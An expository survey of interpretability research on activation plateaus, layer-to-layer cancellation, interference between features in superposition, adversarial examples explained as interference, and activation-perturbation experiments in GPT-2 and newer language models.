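The team also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models of the same family. It was nearly straight in models with random weights and became steeper during training, although the effect levelled off sooner in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Coloured maps of two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space also changed during training, from a smooth blend of colours to solid patches with sharp edges. The models therefore acquire plateaus through training, rather than from the transformer's design alone.

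These regions are much larger than the cells defined by the on/off states of single neurons. A ReLU network computes an exactly linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its on/off patterns divide the space into small cells, or polytopes. The Qwen2 models use smooth gates instead of ReLUs, but a gate's sign plays a comparable role. The last layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates, and hundreds or thousands of them had different signs at the two ends of a path that seemed to cross only one region boundary. A change in a single gate is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's later processing has changed. This count alone doesn't show how many gates switched within a plateau and how many at the boundary, because it compares only the two ends of the path.

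It is also unclear what the regions represent. Janiak and colleagues suggest that they follow differences in meaning. However, among the pairs of book passages, those with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token, unlike those with the steepest. One gentle pair was two unrelated passages ending in "the". After a single layer, the activation at the last position may mostly reflect the token there, so these results are better evidence of regions for tokens with different continuations than of regions for concepts such as bad weather. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models than in the smallest.

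Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated activations towards chosen directions while keeping the length fixed, so the earlier Gemma result may depend on the method. Researchers disagree about how much plateaus prove about features, and the answer depends on comparisons between different directions of perturbation.

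### Where the plateaus come from

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to particular parts of the network. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers. The experimenters used pairs of texts that differed only in their last token, and moved the activation at that token from one version to the other. At each step they calculated a relative distance

|y − a| / (|y − a| + |y − b|)

where y is the resulting activation at a later layer, or the model's final output, and a and b are the values for the two original texts. This distance is 0 at the first text and 1 at the second.

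Each further layer gradually flattened the plateaus and steepened the boundary, much as repeatedly applying f(x) does. When the experimenters measured only after the last layer and varied where the perturbation entered, earlier perturbations produced flatter plateaus. They then kept the number of layers between perturbation and measurement constant and moved both through the network. Plateaus appeared at every depth, although the earlier layers sharpened them somewhat more. The number of layers crossed therefore matters most, and no single layer creates the plateaus. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they perturbed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first.

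To find out which component causes the plateaus, the experimenters froze one type at a time, replacing its outputs with their average over the whole path. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs barely changed the curves. Attention could also produce plateaus, because it divides its weight among tokens with the softmax function, and once one token has nearly all the weight or almost none, further changes to its score have little effect. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also observed that MLPs are mainly responsible in newer models.

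LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the activation before it enters each component, was another possible cause of the plateaus. However, a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. That version was made by further training the ordinary model to work without LayerNorm, so its MLPs may have learned to do what LayerNorm does in the original. The result shows that plateaus can exist without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still contribute to them in ordinary models.

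The experimenters also measured the size of each MLP's Jacobian at each step, as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary. The peak was narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers had already moved most of the intermediate activations away from the boundary. Gates also changed sign moderately more often per unit of distance at the boundary. They evidently switch inside the plateaus too, which supports Janiak and colleagues' view that one region contains many polytopes.

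These experiments show how plateaus can arise, but nobody has established what share of ordinary activations sit on one. The published curves follow very few pairs of prompts, mainly one with a clear plateau and one without. So even within the same model, some token changes alter the output at a nearly steady rate.

### Separate basins for real activations

Finlayson and colleagues offer broader evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around a circle, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed in response. Real activations sat in regions where the output changed slowly, which they call basins. When the circle passed through two unrelated real activations, each had its own basin. Between the basins was a region where the output changed quickly and the layers pushed nearby points apart.

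Synthetic activations with the same average and pattern of variation as the real ones also sat in slow regions, but any two of them generally shared one basin with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 across the three models. This is hard to explain if the layers simply damp all disturbances near typical activations, because the synthetic activations were typical in both matched statistics. The barriers seem to depend on the particular combinations of activation values that real text produces.

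Real activations grow moderately in length at each layer. The synthetic activations often shrank at first, but after more layers their growth approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards the natural regions. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that a disturbed activation returns to the region it came from. For example, a score that noise has pushed from 0.52 to 0.48 also ends up at a natural value, but the wrong one.

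The team describes the work as largely exploratory. In some experiments, they removed the preceding text, leaving only a start marker, to isolate the MLPs. They also expect more complicated behavior for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, which are the cases that matter most for paraphrases.

### Does the network recover from a displaced activation?

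Other experimenters have shifted an activation and followed the change through the remaining layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector was injected into the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1, and the component of the disturbance along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

The first of these measurements is weak evidence of recovery, since the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. Suppose an activation of length 10 receives a disturbance of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed versions is 0.89. If later layers add the same vectors to both until the undisturbed version has length 40, the cosine rises to 0.99 even though the disturbance hasn't shrunk. Growth of the residual stream can't explain the decay along the injected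 direction, so that decay is better evidence that later layers oppose the disturbance. But part of the disturbance may have moved into other directions, where it could still affect a detector.

The evidence on depth is mixed. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that moved the residual stream to distant points at several layers. The stream recovered fairly reliably from displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but poorly at layer 0 and worse at layer 31, the penultimate layer, where almost no layers remained to undo the change. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early layers mostly damp small disturbances and deeper layers amplify them. These results don't directly contradict each other, because one experiment used large displacements and the other small ones, and they measured different things. Still, given these results,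 the existence of plateaus is not enough reason to assume that a disturbance shrinks at every layer.

### Layers that cancel the previous layer

Layers partly undo one another's changes even without any outside disturbance. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026, revised from a paper presented in 2025), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so they tended to point in partly opposite directions. Vectors from layers further apart did not. If layers only built on earlier results, the vectors from neighbouring layers would point in similar or unrelated directions.

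A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. If both vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first just added. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families that the team examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

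To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added back some of what was missing, especially early in the network. The relationship was close to linear, so the opposition can't just reflect a third factor that influences both layers.

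The cancellation is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues analysed A, which describes how a layer's own output responds to a disturbance. If A turns a disturbance v into λv, then I + A multiplies it by 1 + λ. When neighbouring layers opposed each other, the λ values for the main directions in the first layer's contribution clustered around −1, where the second layer removes the component completely, and 0.5, where it makes the component 50% larger. When neighbouring layers didn't oppose each other, the values clustered around 0.

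The analysis used a symmetrised version of A, which shows how the layer changes a component along its own direction but not what the layer adds in other directions. When λ = −1, the layer may therefore have discarded the component's information from the stream or rewritten it along a different direction. If it was rewritten, a detector at the next layer could still recover it by reading along the new direction.

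Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, after attention has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions before the next layer removes those that don't fit. Consistent with this, cancellation was more common for numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and increased with the length of the preceding text. The team did not test the hypothesis directly.

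If this is right, a sparse autoencoder at a single layer reads a mixture of lasting features and components that later layers will soon erase. A latent with a large margin could then still be a poor guide to what the network uses later. A perturbation could also flip a latent without consequence because the next layer would have erased that component anyway. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why many active latents seem irrelevant to the text on which they fire, although bad labels or a poorly trained dictionary could also explain it. One could check by testing whether a related direction is still active a layer or two later.

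This cancellation is probably not what produces plateaus. Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in GPT-2 or Phi, yet Janiak and colleagues saw plateau-like curves in both families. Gemma has cancellation between layers but showed no clear plateaus in Janiak and colleagues' test. The two may still interact where they occur together, but evidence of one shouldn't count as evidence of the other.

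### Recovery over later tokens

A language model can also recover after a disturbance has affected its output, because it reads its own words as input for the next token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant concepts by adding a fixed vector to their activations as they answered simple questions. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, explicitly started again and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Without steering, no response contained a second attempt. Switching off 26 latents associated with off-topic text cut the share of responses with a second attempt from 7.4%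 to 5.5%. Even the improved answers sometimes contained traces of the irrelevant concept.

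## Interference between features that share dimensions

Features in superposition interfere with one another even when the input is unchanged, so the detection of a feature has to withstand this interference as well as any changes to the input. The size of the interference depends on how many features are active and how many dimensions they share.

### How large the false signal is

Suppose that k features are active, each with strength 1, and that their directions w₁, w₂, …, wₖ are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. A detector for some inactive feature reads the activation along that feature's own direction v. The score should be zero, but it is

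v · w₁ + v · w₂ + … + v · wₖ

Each overlap v · wᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative, and its square averages 1/d, as it did for random noise. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/d, and the score has a standard deviation of

√(k/d)

If the features differ in strength, the sum of their squared strengths takes the place of k.

With 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.125. Suppose the network has 100,000 features and each detector has a threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present. An inactive feature's detector fires only if the interference exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about 0.003% of the time. Because nearly 100,000 features are inactive, there are still about 3 false detections per activation. Active features are about as unlikely to fall below 0.5, and there are only 64 of them,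 so the detectors almost never miss one.

Since false detections are much more common than misses here, a higher threshold works better. At 0.6, the expected number of false detections drops to 0.08, while that of misses rises only to 0.04. Extra dimensions help even more. With 8,192 dimensions and the original threshold of 0.5, the expected number of false detections is below 0.001.

These low error rates depend on positive and negative overlaps cancelling. A typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64. If all 64 active features had positive overlaps of this size, they would add up to 1.0, the score of a feature that is present. A threshold that works for typical interference therefore fails in the worst case. An attacker who could choose which features to activate would need far fewer than 64, because among 100,000 random directions, the nine that overlap most with v would usually push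 its score past 0.5.

### Why interference builds up

Suppose that each of four layers adds independent interference of this size and that nothing removes it. The variance is then four times as large, and the standard deviation doubles to 0.25. The threshold of 0.5 is then only two standard deviations away, so about 2,300 inactive features fire.

A layer could prevent this by resetting every score above 0.5 to 1 and every other score to 0, a harsher version of the restoring function in the previous section. But the reset also turns each false detection into a full-strength feature, which then interferes with the other features. If every layer resets the scores and writes the features along new random directions, the number of false features after successive layers is roughly 3, 8, 16, 33, 90, 600 and 11,000. A deep computation in superposition therefore has to remove interference repeatedly,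 with almost no mistakes left each time.

### A layer that removes interference

The imaginary reset also needs a separate threshold for each of the 100,000 features, but a layer with 4,096 neurons doesn't have that many. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can sometimes perform the reset with far fewer neurons than features.

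Hänni and colleagues assume that features are Boolean, meaning that each is either 0 or 1, and that at most s of them are active at any step. They also require that, for each feature, the dot product of the activation with some fixed vector lie within a small error ε of the feature's true value on every input. This is stricter than requiring a threshold to separate the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, because the gap between the two groups could be arbitrarily narrow. They show that if two features meet only the weaker requirement, there may be no MLP layer after which any threshold can detect whether both are present.

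Their correcting layer gives every feature a new direction, with +1 or −1 at about √(d/s) random neurons and zeros elsewhere. The layer computes each feature's score along its old direction, then adds or subtracts that score at each of the feature's new neurons, depending on the sign there. It then rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Boolean features are 0 or 1, so the totals would be whole numbers without interference. Interference shifts them slightly, and rounding removes any shift smaller than one third.

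Rounding can fail if the errors of many features add up to more than one third at a single neuron, or if three or more active features share a neuron and take its correct total beyond 2. The new directions also overlap, so the output still contains some interference. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this interference is at most about √(s/d) for any amount of input interference that the layer can handle, so errors don't accumulate from one correction to the next.

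The network in the main theorem alternates these correcting layers with layers that compute. The computing layers emulate a Boolean circuit, in which simple gates such as AND and OR produce new features from old ones in a series of steps. If the circuit has m features at each step, and at most s of them are active, a network of width about m^(2/3) × s² can emulate it, ignoring logarithmic factors. The circuit can have up to a fixed power of m steps, and the network needs two layers for each. The result holds for all but a negligible share of the inputs that meet the sparsity condition. Hänni and colleagues note that the error could grow exponentially with depth without the correcting layers.

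These guarantees apply to very large networks and do not cover the example with 64 active features. The proof assumes that s is below the cube root of d, which is 16 for 4,096 dimensions. If we build the correcting layer for the example anyway, each neuron adds up the errors of about 195 features. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.125, so the total error has a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is too large for rounding to the nearest whole number to correct.

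The same paper proves that a dot product can recover the AND of any two features, with little error, from a wide enough layer with random weights. A detector for "French and formal" could therefore work well even if the network never uses that combination.

Hänni and colleagues regard the activation plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence that real networks correct errors. Comparing the effects of perturbations in different directions would be a stronger test.

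### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, look for the smallest network that can compute a given number of features. Their lower limit comes from counting. Suppose that a network has to compute the AND of m′ pairs of features, and that only its parameters determine which pairs. With B bits of parameters, it can take at most 2^B forms, so it can handle at most 2^B different lists of pairs. There are so many possible lists that B has to grow at least in proportion to m′ log m′. A square layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight takes a fixed number of bits, n has to grow at least as fast as

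√(m′ log m′)

A layer with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although its activation could represent exponentially many. This limit holds for any activation function, and even for networks that give wrong answers on some inputs. Random directions make it easy to store features in superposition, but a network also needs enough parameters to specify how it combines them.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with a width proportional to √m′ log m′. Each AND has its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The layer sends both input features to that channel, adds them and subtracts 1, so a ReLU outputs 1 only if both are active. Because channels overlap, each picks up some stray activity, which the next layer dilutes by averaging over the channel. A few more ReLU steps then push values below one half to 0 and values near 1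 to exactly 1. The output has no errors, so any number of these computations can follow one another. Like Hänni and colleagues' network, this one can be deep only because it keeps removing interference.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, and Adler and Shavit's needs about m^(1/2). For a million features, these come to 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, but a single factor of log₂ m, which is about 20, would raise the second figure to 20,000. The formulas therefore don't show which network would be smaller at realistic sizes. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy version of the AND task, describes both as sparse constructions with asymptotic error bounds, which apply only as networks become very large.

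Adler and Shavit's main construction also allows only two features to be active at once. Allowing v active features requires an extra factor of about v × 2^v × log m. For v = 64, 2^v alone is about 1.8 × 10^19.

### Few errors on average, or none at all

A layer that computes many features from the same activation can reasonably be called accurate if the average number of wrong outputs is close to zero, or if all outputs are correct on almost every input. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two standards can require different numbers of dimensions.

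In the main example, m Boolean features have random directions, k of them are active, and a single layer of threshold detectors computes the AND of every pair. The detector for a pair adds the two features' scores. Without interference, the total is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural threshold is 1.5. If only one of the two features is active, the detector fires falsely when interference adds more than 0.5 to the total.

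The errors are not independent, because the totals for all pairs come from the same 100,000 feature scores. With 64 of the 100,000 features active, about 6.4 million pairs contain exactly one active feature. If the threshold is 1.5 and one active feature scores 1.3 instead of 1, every pair that combines it with an inactive feature scoring more than 0.2 fires falsely. In 12,000 dimensions, that would affect about 300 pairs. Such inputs are rare, but they raise the average number of wrong outputs, which would be about 4 per input even though roughly 60% of inputs would have none.

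Li, Jiang and colleagues calculate how many dimensions each standard needs when k and m are large. If the logarithm of k is negligible compared with that of m, the requirements are as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

| Threshold for a pair | Average number of errors near zero | All outputs almost always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16 k ln m | 8 k ln m |
| Best choice | 4 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

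At either threshold, complete correctness needs only half as many dimensions, although it sounds like the stricter standard. The ball and box in the paper's title explain this gap. The average depends on each detector separately, so it would be the same if all pairs had independent interference. The most extreme values of independent interference reach about equally far in every direction, like a ball. Complete correctness depends on the largest score among active features and the largest among inactive ones, and these two limits form a box that fits inside the ball. The gap closes when ln k and ln m are about equal, and all four requirements then become 32 k ln k.

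The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of standard. In a simulation with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, a well-chosen threshold gave fully correct outputs on 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold of 1.5 with the same number of dimensions did so on only 2. A more extreme simulation, with far more features than any real network could have, produced no errors in 4,096 trials, even though the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10^19. So a test on ordinary inputs can miss rare failures that involve huge numbers of detections.

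Neither standard protects against an attacker. The calculations assume that the active features are selected at random, so their overlaps mostly cancel. If an attacker can choose the features after seeing their directions, interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and the number of dimensions needed for the AND task rises from the order of k ln m to the order of k² ln m. An attacker who can alter the activation directly needs a change of length about 1, while the activation has a length of about √k, or 8 in the example.

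The bounds also depend on how the network stores its features. With an unrestricted nonlinear code, 2k numbers are enough to compute every pairwise AND with threshold detectors, but the margins may be tiny. The larger requirement of order k ln m therefore comes from reading features from random directions, not from a limit on how much information an activation can hold.

### Boolean features and real ones

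Hänni and colleagues' theorem, both of Adler and Shavit's bounds, and Li, Jiang and colleagues' results on reliable computation all concern features that are exactly 0 or 1. None has been proved for features that vary continuously. The formula √(k/d) is more general, since it assumes only that the features' directions are random, and it can account for features of different strengths.

The restriction to binary features matters most for error correction. Rounding corrects a binary feature because any value between 0 and 1 must be an error. If a feature varied in strength, rounding would erase real differences, as would the restoring function. Features in language models may well vary in this way, since binary latents reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary ones in experiments by Quirke and colleagues. A network could still protect such a feature by rounding it to several levels,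 but the theorems don't cover that case.

It is also an open question whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse, according to Hänni and colleagues, who allow that their whole way of looking at neural computation could be "thoroughly confused".

Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks after ordinary training. However, Li, Jiang and colleagues caution that networks trained on the AND task need not use the mechanisms in the theoretical constructions.

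### Adversarial examples as interference

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network gives the wrong answer, although a person would still give the right one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might make networks vulnerable to these examples, because an attacker can add a little of many unrelated features so that their interference adds up in the same direction.

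A hypothetical classifier has to identify the largest of four quantities, x₁ to x₄, but can pass only two numbers to its last layer. It assigns the four classes the directions right, up, left and down. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄, and the scores for classes 3 and 4 are the negatives of these. For the input (1.0, 0.9, 0, 0), classes 1 and 2 score 1.0 and 0.9, so the classifier correctly picks class 1.

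If the first quantity falls by 0.034 and the second and third rise by the same amount, the first is still the largest, at 0.966 compared with 0.934. But the two scores are now 0.932 and 0.934, so the classifier picks class 2. The third quantity caused this error even though it is irrelevant to which of the first two is larger. With four dimensions, each class could have its own perpendicular direction, and this mistake would be impossible.

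Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied trained networks with the same kind of bottleneck. Each class has one or more inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Applying this rule again after an attack can confirm that the network's answer has changed while the correct answer has not. The networks were more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs.

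If the network is linear, the best way to move it from class j to class k is to change each input in proportion to

eᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where eᵢ is the direction that the network gives to that input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions of the two classes. If all classes had perpendicular directions, this would be zero for evidence about any third class. In superposition it usually isn't, so the best attack also changes inputs that should be irrelevant.

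Stevinson and colleagues then ran a standard attack, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. The changes it found closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random changes. The two would agree whether or not the features were in superposition, because in a linear network the attack follows the same gradient from which the formula is derived. The better evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples is that the attacks changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same.

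The experiments also suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. Correlations between inputs influence how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data can develop similar patterns of interference. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

### Which way the cause runs

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing the amount of superposition in a network changes its vulnerability. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. When each feature appears in fewer inputs, the network can tolerate more interference and represents more features. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the share of inputs that contain a given feature from 100% down to 10%. They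 attacked each network with changes one tenth as long as the average input.

Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where features formed pairs with opposite directions, perhaps because each feature then interfered with only one other. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition. Making features rarer also changes the networks' training and test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with rarer features look less vulnerable, so it would hide part of the effect instead of creating it.

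When the training data included attacked inputs, the resulting networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In one comparison, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. These toy networks thus provide evidence that superposition and robustness influence each other. Many of the robust networks were even harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition.

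Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. They compared an ordinary version with three trained to resist attacks of increasing size. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With 8, 16 or 32 active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. This fits the idea that robust networks have less superposition, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no other explanation. But robust training may discard fine detail, which could make activations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. The experiment also changes robustness and observes a proxy for superposition, so it can't show that superposition makes ResNet18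 vulnerable.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to changing superposition itself in their tests on real images. They trained vision transformers on four image collections and added a narrow layer just before the final classification. For a collection with 100 classes, this layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions. They report that successful attacks had the structure predicted by the overlaps between class directions. However, the final layer is linear, so any successful attack has to move that layer's input towards the new class's direction relative to the old one. This result confirms how attacks work at the last step, but doesn't show that attacks would fail without the overlap. A narrower layer may also discard useful information, so its effects could have causes other than interference.

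Networks often have more output directions than dimensions at the last layer. ResNet-18 assigns images to 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, so neither model's output directions can all be perpendicular.

### The rival explanation from fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from patterns in the training data that predict the correct label but are easy for an attacker to change. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network that relies on this texture will do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it mistake a dog for a cat by adding the texture to the dog's photograph. On this view, the network could be vulnerable even if it had a separate dimension for every feature.

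Their most striking evidence came from deliberately mislabelled data. They altered images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, gave the images that wrong label and trained a new network on them. The new network still learned to classify unaltered images correctly. Alterations that only exploited accidents in the first network's geometry would have given the new network nothing useful to learn, so these must have contained real information about the classes they imitated.

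Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack through interference would also contain useful information, because it activates a mixture of features that the first network uses. This could explain the result, but only if the new network can learn something about the imitated class from that mixture. The high transfer rates in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks make this explanation more plausible, since networks with similar arrangements of features respond to the same attacks. But those rates don't establish that the explanation holds for the mislabelled photographs.

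The two explanations are compatible. Attacks succeed in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task even though every input is genuine evidence for one class and there is no misleading texture. Superposition can therefore produce adversarial examples without fragile patterns in the data, and Stevinson and colleagues describe it as a sufficient but not a necessary cause. Gorton and Lewis consider that it might be the main cause. Testing this would require reducing superposition in a real image classifier without changing what it learns from the data, then measuring how much of the vulnerability remained. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for controlling superposition in real models.

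## Tests that perturb activations directly

Theories of computation in superposition predict that a network removes interference between features. If it does, a small disturbance to its activations should have little effect in most directions and more along feature directions. Researchers test this by changing an activation inside a trained model and measuring how much the later layers change. The result depends heavily on the disturbance used for comparison, and several early findings weakened when they chose a fairer one.

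### Rotating an activation

The experimenter runs a text through the model as far as a chosen layer, takes the activation a at the last token and rotates it by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × |a| × d

Here d is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. The remaining layers process a(α), and the experimenter measures how far a late activation, or the model's output, has moved from its unperturbed value. Repeating this at many angles α gives a curve that starts nearly flat if the activation sits on a plateau.

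Rotating an activation leaves its length unchanged, whereas adding a vector usually changes it. For example, adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 doubles the activation's length if the two are parallel, but turns the activation by 45 degrees if they are at right angles. LayerNorm cancels most of a change in length, so these two additions could have very different effects for reasons unrelated to features.

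The direction of the perturbation matters even more. A rotation by 40 degrees shrinks the original activation to 77% of its length and adds a new component 64% as long as the original. If the new component points along one feature, that feature's score changes by 64% of the activation's length, whereas a new component in a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically changes the score along any given direction by only about 2.3% of that length.

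Experimenters usually perturb an early layer and measure near the end, because plateaus sharpen with the number of layers in between, as Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus*. Many measure the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability after the disturbance, this is the sum over all tokens of

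P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence is zero when the disturbance leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If the model originally gives two words a 50% chance each and the disturbance changes this to 90% and 10%, it is about 0.5.

KL divergence grows with the square of small changes in the predictions, so its curve starts flat even without a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations after the last layer, where no later layer could correct an error, and still saw a step-like KL curve. They therefore relied mainly on distances between late activations.

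### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is a perturbed version of the original. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small with such reconstructions over 2 million tokens of text and, as a baseline, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. Replacing the activation at only one token still gave a ratio above 2, so the gap did not come from errors accumulating across tokens.

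Gurnee took this as a sign that autoencoders make systematic errors, so a smaller reconstruction error might not mean a more faithful reconstruction. A commenter on the post suggested a more favourable interpretation, in which the autoencoder has learned roughly the right feature directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong. Its errors would then be concentrated in a few directions and could push the values along them over a threshold. Random noise changes the activation only slightly along each direction that later layers read, so error correction could remove it.

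Gurnee replied that if this were the whole explanation, almost every reconstruction should do more damage than almost every random point. But in comparisons of individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points, and others did far more.

Gurnee also considered a simpler explanation, that evenly spread noise is a poor baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers may barely use the directions with little variation. If later layers used only a tenth of the dimensions, evenly spread noise would have only about a third of its length in directions where it could have an effect. An autoencoder's errors would look more harmful by comparison, even if they had nothing to do with features.

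### Real and random activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, dealt with this uneven variation by generating random activations with the same average and covariance as real ones, so that they varied as much as real ones in every direction. They perturbed GPT-2 small after its first layer, using texts of ten tokens.

Rotating a real activation in random directions barely changed the model's predictions until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but rotating a random activation began to change them immediately. This fits the idea that a network corrects small errors around the activations it normally encounters. But Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, cautioned that the result might only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". Training does nothing to make a model's output stable around activations that no text produces.

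The contrast may also be weaker in other models. Finlayson and colleagues found that the output changed slowly even around random activations with matched statistics, though they used newer models and measured the effect of only a few layers.

Heimersheim and Mendel then started from a real activation and varied the direction. Moving towards the activation of an unrelated text ended the plateau sooner than moving towards a random activation. Heimersheim's explanation was that two real activations differ in perhaps a couple of hundred features, so moving from one towards the other changes a few features enough to cross a correction threshold, while a random direction spreads the same disturbance over many more features.

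If so, the network should be more sensitive to perturbations towards real activations than to perturbations in nearby directions. Heimersheim mixed one direction towards a real activation with two random ones, and the unmixed direction had the largest effect. However, this tests only two of the many ways to change a direction in 768 dimensions. Some directions near one made of hundreds of features should have an even larger effect, because they concentrate the perturbation in fewer features.

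### The effect of subtracting the original

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this second comparison. The direction from an activation a to another, b, is b − a, so a step along it also removes part of a. Suppose a comes from the sentence about the ferry and b from a soup recipe. The step adds cooking features but also weakens the features for bad weather and travel delays, and this weakening alone could change the model's predictions. Jack Lindsey had already found that removing a latent from an activation has a much larger effect than doubling that latent.

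Lee and Heimersheim therefore introduced mixture directions, b − c, where neither b nor c is the activation under test. If activations are sums of features, a mixture of two real activations is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths. They compared five kinds of direction at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

| Kind of direction | Formula | Subtracts the original a? |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread random | random vector | no |
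| Random difference | random activation − a | yes |
| Real difference | real activation − a | yes |
| Random mixture | random activation − another random activation | no |
| Real mixture | real activation − another real activation | no |

Perturbations of the same length changed the predictions more when they subtracted the original activation. Real differences had a larger effect than random differences, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found, but real and random mixtures had almost the same effect. Real directions no longer seemed very special, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in it.

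The cause of the original gap is less clear. Both kinds of difference subtract a, so subtraction alone does not obviously explain why real differences had more effect. It may matter that a step towards another real activation leads to a point where the model makes a definite, different prediction, while a step towards a random activation or along a mixture does not.

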